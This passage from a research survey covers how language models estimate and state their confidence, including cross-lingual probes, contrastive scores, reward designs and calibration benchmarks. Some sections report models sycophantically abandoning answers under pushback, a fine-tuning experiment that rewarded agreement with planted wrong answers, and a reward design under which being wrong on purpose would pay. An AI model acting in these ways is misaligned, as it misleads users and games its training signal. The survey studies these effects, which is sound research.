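The score can't serve as a measure of confidence for new answers, though. Fastowski and colleagues tested only answers they already knew to be right and deliberately left out confident errors. An error that a model repeats at every temperature would be just as durable as a well-learned fact.

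### Probes in other languages

Translation is a harder test than paraphrase because it changes every word and tests some models in languages on which they had little training. Mahaut and colleagues translated the T-REx statements into French and Polish and applied the probe they had trained on English. Depending on the model, the probe's AUPRC was 0.73 to 0.91 in French and 0.61 to 0.91 in Polish. Chance is again 0.5.

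Scores for single facts carried over less evenly to other languages. In the models with at least 40 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the English and translated scores was 0.87 to 0.92 for French and 0.77 to 0.87 for Polish. In the instruction-trained Falcon 7B, it was 0.67 for French and 0.35 for Polish. A Polish speaker using that model could get a very different score from an English speaker for the same fact.

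Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, tested probes on a model's own answers, which is closer to ordinary use. They trained a probe only on French and applied it to English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. The probe uses a learned weighted average of the hidden states from all layers, rather than reading one layer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on translated Google questions and on exam questions without the answer options. The table below shows the results for Qwen3 8B on the Google questions, with the probe applied at the end of the answer. The third column is approximate for the five other languages because it is calculated from rounded differences.

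| Language | AUROC, French probe | AUROC, probe trained in that language | ECE, French probe | Share of answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Polish | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| English | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The probe works in languages it was never trained on, so part of what it learned is not specific to French. When the researchers removed layers, the middle ones mattered most, which fits earlier findings that these layers represent different languages in similar ways. In Japanese, the gap between 0.64 and 0.87 shows that the hidden states contain information that the French probe mostly misses.

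Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that ranking gets worse roughly with linguistic distance from French, and that calibration depends more on the gap between the model's accuracy in the new language and in French. Both patterns have clear exceptions. In the table, the probe ranks answers better in Russian than in English, although English is closer to French. On the exam questions, Qwen3 8B was right 27% of the time in French and 22% in Russian, yet the probe's ECE rose from 0.16 to 0.42, which is too large an increase for a five-point drop in accuracy to explain.

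Simpler estimators sometimes did better. In Japanese, on the Google questions, the length-normalised probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.81, well above the French probe's 0.64. Its ECE was worse, at 0.56 against the probe's 0.16, but giving every answer a score of 0.18, the model's accuracy in French, would have done better than the probe, with an ECE of about 0.06 in Japanese. The Japanese results are less certain than the others, because the GPT-4.1 grader agreed less well with native speakers in Japanese and mostly erred by marking right answers wrong.

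### One sentence under two descriptions

Sequence probability mixes the truth of a statement with the familiarity of its words. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, try to cancel the second part. They compute the probability of the same sentence $y$ twice, once after a prompt that describes a factual statement and once after a prompt that describes a non-factual one. Call these probabilities $q_1(y)$ and $q_0(y)$. The score is

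$$p = \sigma\big(\ln q_1(y) - \ln q_0(y) + \alpha\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the log-odds that a statement is true before anyone looks at it, or 0 if half the statements are true. In practice, the researchers divide the log-probabilities by the sentence's length and average over five pairs of prompts.

Suppose a sentence has an average log-probability of −2.0 per token after the first prompt and −2.2 after the second. The difference is 0.2, so the score is 0.55. If an awkward wording lowers both averages by 0.5, the difference and the score stay the same.

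A short argument shows when this helps calibration. By Bayes' rule, the formula without length division would give the exact probability of truth if $q_1$ and $q_0$ were the real distributions of true and false statements. Suppose instead that each log-probability has an error with the same mean, variance $s^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with the other error. The error in their difference then has a variance of $2s^2(1-\rho)$. The slope of $\sigma$ is at most $1/4$, so

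$$\text{calibration error} \le \tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{2 s^2 (1-\rho)} = \frac{s}{2\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

The bound approaches zero as the two errors become identical. It applies to whole-sentence probabilities, but the scores in the experiments use length-adjusted probabilities. Srey and colleagues acknowledge that only measurement can show whether the errors coincide.

They tested the method on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages, using 12 Qwen and Gemma models of up to 14 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-trained version. On average, the method had the lowest ECE of the ten compared, 0.115. Sentence probability, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, was next with 0.129, and normalised P(True) had 0.206. At ranking true statements above false ones, the method (AUROC 0.689) was about level with normalised P(True) (0.694) and far better than sentence probability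 (0.567).

The averages conceal where the calibration gain comes from:

| Language | Contrast, ECE | Contrast, Brier | Contrast, AUROC | Sentence probability, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Spanish | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| French | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Thai | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Hindi | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.17 |

Sentence probability had the lower ECE in six of the eight languages, so the new method's overall lead comes from Hindi and Thai, the two languages where it ranked statements worst. Its scores there are close to 0.5. On a test where about half the statements are true, a constant score of 0.5 has an ECE near 0 and a Brier score of 0.25. The least informative scores therefore have the best calibration figures in the table, as Srey and colleagues point out. The other methods also ranked statements poorly in Hindi and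 Thai, so the contrast isn't the main cause of the poor ranking.

The low ECE also depends on an even mix of true and false statements. When the researchers skewed the mix to as much as 90% true or 90% false, the ECE rose to about 0.4. A score near 0.5 is off by 0.4 if 90% of the statements are true. Setting $\alpha$ to the correct value brought the ECE down to as low as 0.04, but users rarely know what share of a model's statements is true.

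Further training can recover some of the lost ranking ability without labels in the target language. Srey and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters so that the difference between the two log-probabilities of a Hindi sentence would match the difference for its English translation. The AUROC in Hindi rose from 0.57 to 0.71, compared with 0.88 in English. This method requires translated sentence pairs, and it can also transfer errors in the English scores to the target language.

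### Pushback from a user or another model

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* cites work in which asking models "Are you sure?" often led them to change their answers, even though the question adds no facts about the subject. A plausible reason, according to the paper, is that people seldom ask this about an answer they agree with, so the question suggests that the answer is wrong.

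Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind...*, compared such effects with a standard for how much a model should change its mind. Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, chose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt then gave Gemma the answer and accuracy of another language model and let it change its choice. The researchers invented this other model, so they could set its answer and its accuracy (from 50% to 100%). They calculated Gemma's confidence from the probabilities of the two options, after temperature scaling.

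Bayes' rule gives the ideal response. If the model's confidence in its first choice is $p$ and an adviser with accuracy $a$ disagrees, the new confidence should be

$$p' = \frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)a}$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $a = 0.7$, the formula gives 0.63, so the model should become less confident but keep its answer. An adviser that is right half the time on a two-way choice should have no effect. The models departed from this rule by giving opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice. The formula assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's own, which is doubtful here because the prompt described the two as models trained on the same data.

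Gemma showed the opposite bias when the prompt displayed its first answer. It changed that answer in 13.1% of cases, compared with 32.5% when the prompt hid it. With the answer displayed, Gemma never changed it after supporting or neutral advice. Those made up two thirds of the cases, so opposing advice must have changed the answer about 39% of the time. Displaying the first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it, although the display added no evidence about the city.

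A confidence score taken late in a conversation can therefore be too high because the conversation already contains the model's own answer, or too low because someone has objected. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the two influences by asking neutral follow-up questions, which request more detail without agreeing or disagreeing. Users can address this by asking the question again in a new conversation. The evidence from Gemma is about token probabilities and advice presented as coming from a model, so it doesn't show how much a human user's objection would change a percentage that a model writes out.

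Training can make a model more deferential. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment that used reinforcement learning to reward a model for agreeing with planted wrong answers. On exam questions it had not seen in training, the model's confidence estimates needed a larger correction than those of either the original model or one fine-tuned without the planted answers. Even after recalibration, its errors kept a pattern that was absent from the other fine-tuned model's errors.

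## Tests on subjects and formats absent from the training data

Probes learn from labelled answers, as do models trained to state their confidence. Both can do very well on questions like those they learned from, but a hospital or a law firm will ask other questions. A probe may have learned a general sign of truth in the hidden states, or only a pattern that happened to accompany right answers in one dataset. The evidence so far is mixed. Kadavath and colleagues' trivia classifier kept some ranking ability on new tasks but lost its calibration, and probes trained in one language worked unevenly in others.

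### The same kind of fact from another dataset

Mahaut and colleagues applied the probes they had trained on T-REx sentences, without retraining, to statements made from PopQA. Each statement had the form "The answer to [question] is [answer]". Half were true, so chance is again an AUPRC of 0.5. The false ones used the answer to another question of the same type, such as "South Korea" for the country in which Washington lies. The T-REx column below is calculated from the drops they report.

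| Model | T-REx (familiar) | PopQA (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B, instruction-trained | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Mixtral | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-trained | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Falcon 7B, instruction-trained | 0.87 | 0.59 |

Every probe still beat chance on PopQA. (The paper's text gives 0.62 as the lowest score, but its table has 0.59.) But a probe's score on familiar data is a poor predictor of its score on new data. The probes for the two Mistral 7B models both scored 0.93 on T-REx, but on PopQA one scored 0.75 and the other 0.62.

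Mahaut and colleagues suggest that a probe transfers less well if the model does poorly on the new material. This is plausible, since a probe can't detect a fact that the model never learned. Mistral 7B answered 14% of the PopQA questions correctly, and the instruction-trained Falcon 40B answered 23%. A probe trained on PopQA statements would show how much of the drop comes from missing knowledge and how much from the probe, but the comparison doesn't include one. PopQA was also a fairly easy test of transfer, because like T-REx it consists of single facts about people and things, and the false statements were again random rather than the model's own mistakes.

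### What helps a probe on familiar data

Papers on probes usually change several things at once: which internal signals the probe reads, how large it is, and how the training answers are produced and graded. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied these one at a time in *From Signals to Transfer*. They compared 19 kinds of probe input on five Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They used seven datasets in three formats: short answers (TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ and StrategyQA) and multiple choice (CommonsenseQA and ARC). They took about 1,000 questions from each dataset and used four fifths of them for training.

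Some inputs were raw hidden states, either from the last token or averaged over the whole answer. Others came from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The "lookback ratio", for example, compares the weight given to the question with the weight given to the answer written so far. A third group summarised the network's activity in a few numbers.

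On familiar data, probes trained on raw signals ranked answers better than those trained on more elaborate summaries. Averaged over all datasets and models, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.83 on averaged hidden states, 0.82 on the last token's state and 0.82 on the lookback ratio, while the best of the summaries reached about 0.76. Larger probes improved results for weak inputs but added little for strong ones, and they generally did worse on new datasets. Most of the gain from labels came from the first 128 to 256, so a probe needs only a few hundred labels to rank familiar answers well.

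Calibration was poorer. The ECE was between 0.21 and 0.23 for the hidden-state probes just mentioned and 0.15 for the best input. Each test set had only about 200 questions, so some of this error is noise. Even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of about 0.07 if its scores were spread evenly over ten bins. The rest is real miscalibration on questions from the same datasets the probes were trained on.

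The quality of the labels also mattered. Srey and colleagues trained probes for Qwen3 8B on grades from ROUGE, AlignScore and a judge model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the judge's grades gave the best probes. ROUGE-L agreed with a human grader on 85% of TriviaQA answers but only 55% of SciQ answers, while the judge agreed on 98% and 94%. The test treated the judge's grades as correct, which favours probes trained on them, but the advantage is probably small because the judge agreed so closely with the human grader.

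Probes usually did worse when the prompt asked for one sentence of reasoning before the answer than when it asked for the answer alone, although the model was no less accurate. Longer reasoning recovered part of the loss. On competition mathematics problems, reasoning improved both Gemma's accuracy and the performance of its probes, so the advice to use bare answers may apply only to questions that need little reasoning.

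### New datasets and new formats

Srey and colleagues then tested probes on datasets that were not in the probes' training data. The first column of numbers below averages all five models and the other two cover only Qwen3 8B, so small differences between the first column and the other two mean little.

| Input to the probe | Same dataset | Other dataset, same format | Other format |
|---|---|---|---|
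| Hidden states, averaged | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Attention to recent tokens | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Internal Variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The raw signals worked almost as well on new subjects as long as the format stayed the same. A probe trained on trivia could rank answers to science questions. Changing the format reduced performance much more, and the attention probes fell almost to chance. The likely reason is that attention depends heavily on the format of the text, so a model that writes "Answer: B" after a list of options divides its attention differently from one that writes a king's name.

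Internal Variance hardly fell. It uses only three numbers: two measures of how much the hidden states disagree from layer to layer, and the average entropy of the token probabilities. Its probe therefore fits only three weights and a constant. A probe on a raw hidden state fits thousands of weights to about 800 examples, so it can far more easily learn patterns specific to one dataset.

The paper concludes that compressed features are more robust, but the table supports this mainly for one of them. The ten highest token probabilities, also a compressed summary, lost much of their advantage. With Gemma, the ranking of the features changed considerably, and none was clearly best.

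Very small probes can be fragile. One of the two layer measures in Internal Variance, used alone, oddly had a higher AUROC on unfamiliar data (0.66 to 0.72) than on familiar data (0.53). A change of dataset can't really make a signal better. A probe with a single input has little to learn except whether high values mean a right or wrong answer, and if it learns the wrong direction, an AUROC of 0.7 becomes 0.3. Srey and colleagues found that probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same test answers in nearly opposite orders.

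### Single claims in long texts

Tests on long answers change the subject, the format and the unit being judged all at once. Srey and colleagues had three models write up to 512 tokens about each of 500 people, artworks, books, cities, events, inventions, landmarks and films. Gemini split the texts into single claims, and GPT-5.4 mini marked each claim as true or false. This gave between 542 and 983 claims per model and subject area.

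They compared probes trained on the seven short-answer datasets, probes trained on 256 claims from one set of biographies, and scores that need no training. These are the average AUROCs over the eight other subject areas:

| Estimator | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token's state, trained on 256 biography claims | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Last token's state, trained on the seven datasets | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
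| Internal Variance, trained on the seven datasets | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Entropy of the token probabilities, untrained | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy from five samples, untrained | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The standard errors are about 0.01, so many of these differences are noise. The probe on the last token's state is among the best estimators on familiar data, but here it is the weakest or nearly the weakest in all three models.

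Entropy alone did as well as the Internal Variance probe, which Srey and colleagues present as a useful starting point for someone without labels in the new subject. The probe was trained on about 7,000 graded answers, while entropy, one of its three inputs, needs none. For long texts of this kind, the training seems to have barely improved ranking.

None of these scores would let a user accept many claims without checking them. If 80% of claims are right, and the scores for right and wrong claims follow bell curves of equal width, then with an AUROC of 0.68, a user who tolerates 5% errors among accepted claims can accept only about 4% of all claims.

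For Qwen3 8B, the probe trained on biography claims had an AUROC of 0.78 on claims from the set of biographies used to train it and 0.65 on a second set, which covered different people and used a slightly different prompt. The probe may have learned patterns specific to the first set, but the drop could also come from a difference in labeling. GPT-5.4 mini checked the first set against reference texts but judged the second from memory, so the two sets of labels don't mean quite the same thing. It marked 33% of Qwen's claims as true in the first set and 67% in the second.

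A probe can also use the hidden states of a different model from the one that wrote the text. When Qwen3 4B processed claims written by Qwen3 8B, the Internal Variance probe had an AUROC of 0.69, about the same as with Qwen3 8B's own hidden states. On Gemma's claims, the probe did better with Qwen3 4B's hidden states (0.63) than with Gemma's own (0.59). Customers of commercial services could therefore run such a probe on a small open model. The results also mean that these probes don't depend on information found only in the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer.

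Other work on long answers has been more encouraging. According to Srey and colleagues, a 2025 study by Han and colleagues found that simple probes detect factual errors in long texts, including texts by other models and about other subjects. In the same year, Shelmanov and colleagues trained larger "uncertainty heads" and also applied them to new subjects. Both studies trained on claims from long texts, so the format stayed the same. This fits the short-answer tests, where a new format hurt performance more than a new subject did.

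### Rewards built on a scoring rule

The other way to use labels is to train the model itself to write a better number. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a program gives each a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. A reward that depends only on whether the answer is right gives the model no reason to state its confidence honestly. A method called RLCR, from Damani and colleagues, adds a penalty taken from the Brier score. With $z = 1$ for a right answer, $z = 0$ for a wrong one, and $c$ for the stated confidence, the reward is

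$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

If the answer has a real chance $q$ of being right, the expected reward works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = q - \big[(c-q)^2 + q(1-q)\big] = q^2 - (c - q)^2$$

The best confidence to report is therefore $c = q$, which gives an expected score of $q^2$. Since $q^2$ rises with $q$, the model also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. Rewarding Doubt, a method from Bani-Harouni and colleagues, uses the logarithmic score, which is $\ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. If a developer added this score to $z$, an answer with an even chance of being right and an honest confidence of 0.5 would score $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average. A deliberately absurd answer with a confidence of 0 would score 0, so the model would do better by being wrong on purpose. Rewarding Doubt avoids this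 problem by starting from a model already trained to answer well and then training only its confidence. It also clips the score so that no single mistake brings an unlimited penalty.

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) train a model with a reward of $2p - p^2$ for a right answer given with confidence $p$ and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. This is RLCR's reward with the square multiplied out. On factual questions, the ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. Giving every answer a confidence equal to the trained model's accuracy would have produced a Brier score of 0.230, so the trained confidence did carry information about individual answers. By the paper's count, the share of errors with a stated confidence above 0.7 fell from 89% to 4%.

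Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a warning marker in the middle of its reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer cost 2 points without it and nothing with it. Leaving aside a penalty for repeating the marker, the model should write it when

$$3.5\,q > 5q - 2(1-q), \quad \text{that is, when } q < \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 0.57$$

The reward thus sets in advance how doubtful an answer must be before the model flags it. A developer who wanted to flag every answer with under 99% confidence would need quite different reward values. After training, the marker and a small probe together triggered a search of outside documents for 576 of 653 wrong answers, compared with 128 of 848 before training.

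### From mathematics to factual questions

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics problems using RLCR and Rewarding Doubt. They tested it on eight mathematics sets and eight sets of general questions, including TriviaQA, PopQA and WebQuestions. The figures are ECEs. The last column adds CalibSFT, a preparatory stage they developed.

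| Test questions | Share right after RLCR | Untrained | RLCR | Rewarding Doubt | CalibSFT, then RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average | 65% | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| General, average | 44% | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| TriviaQA | 55% | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| PopQA | 21% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| WebQuestions | 25% | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

Training on mathematics also improved confidence estimates on factual questions, so the model learned something more general than which mathematics problems are hard. The benefit was smallest on the questions the model knew least about. On PopQA, where four in five answers were wrong, the model's stated confidence after RLCR training was still off by 48 percentage points on average. The ranking of correct answers above wrong ones improved much less than calibration. On the general questions, the AUROC rose from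 0.66 to 0.69 with RLCR and to 0.70 with Rewarding Doubt, while on mathematics it rose from 0.72 to more than 0.8 with both.

Strict grading explains some of the overconfidence. WebQuestions accepts only an exact match with the listed answers, so a correct answer worded differently counts as a confident error. Strict grading can't explain all of it, because the overconfidence also appears on PopQA, which accepts any reply that contains one of several listed names. On Natural Questions, RLCR had a Brier score of 0.44. Assigning every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy on that dataset, would have given a better score of 0.18.

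Wang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the model's habits before training. Qwen3 8B and two other models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their answers, right or wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only numbers that the model actually writes. If the model writes the confidence $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the push that training gives to that number is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

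where $u_i$ is the expected reward for writing $c_i$ and $J$ is the average reward over all the numbers the model might write. Take a question that the model answers correctly 30% of the time, and suppose it can write only 0.95 or 0.30. Under the Brier penalty, the expected rewards are −0.63 and −0.21, so 0.30 is much better. If the model writes 0.30 once in a thousand answers, the push towards it is about 0.0004. If it writes 0.30 in a fifth of its answers, the push is about 0.07, some 160 times as strong.

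The trained models behaved as predicted. Three values made up about two thirds of the confidence scores after RLCR and more than 85% after Rewarding Doubt. With RLCR, accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard mathematics set than on an easy one, but average confidence was less than 10 points lower.

Before reinforcement learning starts, CalibSFT tries to widen the range of confidence values the model gives. It fine-tunes the model on its own answers, replacing each stated confidence with the average of the model's accuracy on that question and the score for that answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model gets a question right 30% of the time, a right answer gets a confidence of 0.65 and a wrong one 0.15. Every confidence value appears equally often in the training set. The model learns confidence from all the answers but reasoning only from the right ones.

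Supervised training on mathematics examples helped all five reinforcement methods that Wang and colleagues tested, though RLCR still had an ECE of 0.32 on PopQA. Used alone, the supervised training made ranking on the general questions worse, lowering AUROC from 0.66 before any training to 0.61. It taught the model to state lower confidence, but not to identify which of its factual answers were more likely to be wrong.

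### A failed training run and a partial rescue

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, reports that supervised training alone failed. He preregistered his plan, including the result that would make him stop. He used Gemma 3 4B, which initially stated near-maximum confidence in 98% of its trivia answers. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and trained the model to state a confidence based on how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

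The plan was to train only on questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. This removed almost every example of low confidence, so the model learned to report 95% confidence in nearly every answer. On new trivia questions, its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. Under the plan, these results were grounds to stop.

Cacioli then dropped the filter, a change he had not planned in advance. The AUROC on trivia rose to 0.774, while accuracy stayed at about 50%. A control model trained on the same answers with the confidence labels shuffled stayed at an AUROC of 0.501, so the gain came from the labels rather than from practice with the format. But the model almost always gave one of two scores. It gave 95% on 498 of 1,000 questions, and 77% of those answers were right. It gave 5% on 494 others, and 22% of those were right.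 A user who took the higher score literally would expect about 25 errors in those 498 answers and get 114.

On MMLU, a set of exam questions absent from the training data, the AUROC was 0.616 after training, compared with 0.535 before, so most of the gain on trivia did not carry over to exam questions. A probe on a middle layer of the untrained model had reached 0.837 on the trivia questions without changing any answers. Even for the kind of question used in training, the hidden states therefore held more information about whether an answer was correct than the trained model's stated confidence did.

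The two-score result came from the training labels. With this small model, 85% of the training questions had either zero or ten correct samples, so most labels were 5% or 95%. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their data, where 61% of the raw labels were exactly 0 or 1. Without the step that evens out the labels, their model gave one of only three confidence values in 92% of its answers.

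### What trained confidence follows

Good results on familiar questions don't show what a model bases its confidence on. To investigate this, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict how well they would do on a multiple-choice question before answering it. They put a linear probe at each model's output and trained the model and probe together. The questions covered science and other academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), medicine (MedMCQA) and arithmetic, and the test questions came from topics left out of training.

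They measured two properties of each answer. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Consistency is how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favour. With $M$ options and an entropy of $H$,

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

If a model assigns 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy on that question is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88. Its confidence should then be almost 0 if it follows accuracy and high if it follows consistency.

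Correlation with accuracy, the usual standard, was 0.73 for the trained probes on the test questions and 0.04 for the percentages that untrained models wrote. But on unfamiliar medical topics, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5 9B followed consistency more closely than accuracy, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.81. It also never went below 0.25, the accuracy of a blind guess, although on many questions the model gave the right option far less than 25% of the time. On arithmetic, trained confidence followed accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.84 for consistency.

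The difference seems to depend on how close the held-out topics were to the training data. The held-out arithmetic topic was easy multiplication, and the models had trained on easy addition and harder multiplication. The held-out medical and academic topics, such as ophthalmology and philosophy, were not as close to anything in the training data. Testing every trained model on every dataset supports this explanation. A positive number below means that confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency.

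| Trained on | Tested on | Correlation with accuracy minus correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic subjects or medicine | −0.14 |
| Academic subjects or medicine | All datasets | −0.13 |

The pattern also held for individual questions. As distance from the nearest training questions increased, the trained confidence matched consistency more closely and accuracy less closely. Distance explained only part of this, with a correlation of 0.49. The link to consistency appeared early in training, while the link to accuracy appeared later and remained limited to questions near the training questions.

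Yax and colleagues compare the consistency signal to judging oneself from the inside and the accuracy signal to doing so from the outside. A model can detect how consistent its answer is on any subject, but it can detect that it is often wrong about a subject only if it has been exposed to its own results on it. When they moved the probe to the middle of the network, it still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy. The consistency signal is therefore present before the model computes its output probabilities, so the probe doesn't simply copy it from them.

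The proof about scores based only on the answer distribution did not cover probes, because hidden states can contain more information than the distribution. Yax and colleagues' results suggest that trained probes make little use of this information in an unfamiliar subject. If so, a trained score would miss many of the same confident, consistent errors that semantic entropy misses, although the trained score needs only one run.

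Calibration also gets worse on unfamiliar subjects. Suppose a model answers very consistently on 1,000 questions in a familiar subject and gets 900 right. A confidence score based on consistency can be trained to give these answers 0.9, which is correct on average. If only 600 of 1,000 equally consistent answers are right in a new subject, the score will still be about 0.9. A user who expects 100 errors will get 400, and won't be able to tell from the scores that the error rate has changed.

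The experiment leaves open whether other probes could do better, because it used small models and multiple-choice questions without reasoning, and its probes had to judge before seeing an answer. Tan and colleagues' probes, which read the finished answer, detected some consistent errors, but they had been trained on labelled examples of such errors from the same dataset. That is compatible with Yax and colleagues' account that a model can learn where it is confidently wrong only from its results on similar questions. A user in a new field would therefore need labelled answers from that field, both to train the estimator and to measure how often it fails.

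## Measurements of stated confidence and abstention in current models

The companies that run the leading commercial models don't release the weights, so outsiders can't train probes on these models. Most evidence about them comes from the confidence they state when asked and from whether they decline to answer.

When a model states its confidence in every answer, a tester can measure calibration and how well the confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Abstention shows only whether the model answered, so it gives a single coverage (the share of questions answered) and a single error rate, as a fixed confidence threshold would. It doesn't rank the answers the model gives, so a user who needs fewer errors can't use it to set a stricter threshold.

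Neither stated confidence nor abstention shows what a model has computed internally. For example, before Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B, the entropy of its first answer token had an AUROC of 0.701, compared with 0.554 for its stated confidence. A model may also refuse for reasons unrelated to what it knows, such as when it won't quote a copyrighted book.

Outsiders also test a service, which may use more than one model. For example, on a leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, one entry for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is labeled "Opus 4.8 Fallback", which suggests that another model answers some of the questions.

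### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues measured the stated confidence of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions. They wrote the questions themselves and keep them private, so that no developer can train on them. The prompt asks for one of four options and a probability from 0 to 100. Each model answered every question three times.

The questions fall into four groups of 50. Spatial questions ask, for example, where a marble is after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Mathematics questions require several exact steps. Word-lookup questions ask for a particular word in a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. "Unknowable" questions concern details such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Only word lookup tests plain recall, and few users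 ask for facts of that kind.

| Tested | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human tester | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 0.141 |
| Random guessing with 25% confidence | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

A model that answers correctly 60% of the time and always states 95% confidence would have a Brier score of about 0.36, close to Flash-Lite's. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's stated confidences were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%.

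Five of the 15 models had a worse Brier score than random guessing, but this doesn't prove that they were badly calibrated. A model that gets half the questions right and always states 50% confidence scores 0.25, which is also worse than guessing. The same is true of any model that always states its actual accuracy as its confidence, if that accuracy is between 25% and 75%. Random guessing scores well because its answers are usually wrong and are given low confidence.

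By the same calculation, the human tester's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones considerably better than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's did, although their Brier scores at the top of the table are almost equal. Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. It would have scored 0.143 by giving every answer 82.7% confidence, so its actual score of 0.103 is an improvement of 0.04. The tester answered 70.5% correctly and would have scored 0.208 with a constant confidence of 70.5%, so the tester's actual score is an improvement of 0.103.

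This human baseline comes from a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. Some of the volunteer's confidence may reflect whether a search had succeeded. The volunteer's accuracy figures are also slightly inconsistent, since those for the four groups (88%, 92%, 56% and 28%) average 66%.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. Most refusals came from OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models on word-lookup questions, the only group that tests recall, usually because the model wouldn't reproduce copyrighted text. These models' scores therefore partly reflect copyright policy.

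On the unknowable questions, the high-performing models usually stated 25% confidence but guessed correctly more often than that. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four groups. Underconfidence is the safer error, but it would lead a user with a fixed confidence threshold to reject answers that were likely enough to be correct.

### AA-Omniscience and the hallucination rate

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures when models decline to answer. The benchmark, made for Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers used leading models' answers to make sure the questions were difficult. Models answer without search or other tools. In the prompt, the researchers tell them to answer only if they are confident, because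 declining is better than being wrong.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades each reply. With $c$ for the number of correct replies, $p$ for partially correct ones, $i$ for incorrect ones and $a$ for abstentions, the two main measures are

$$\text{index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

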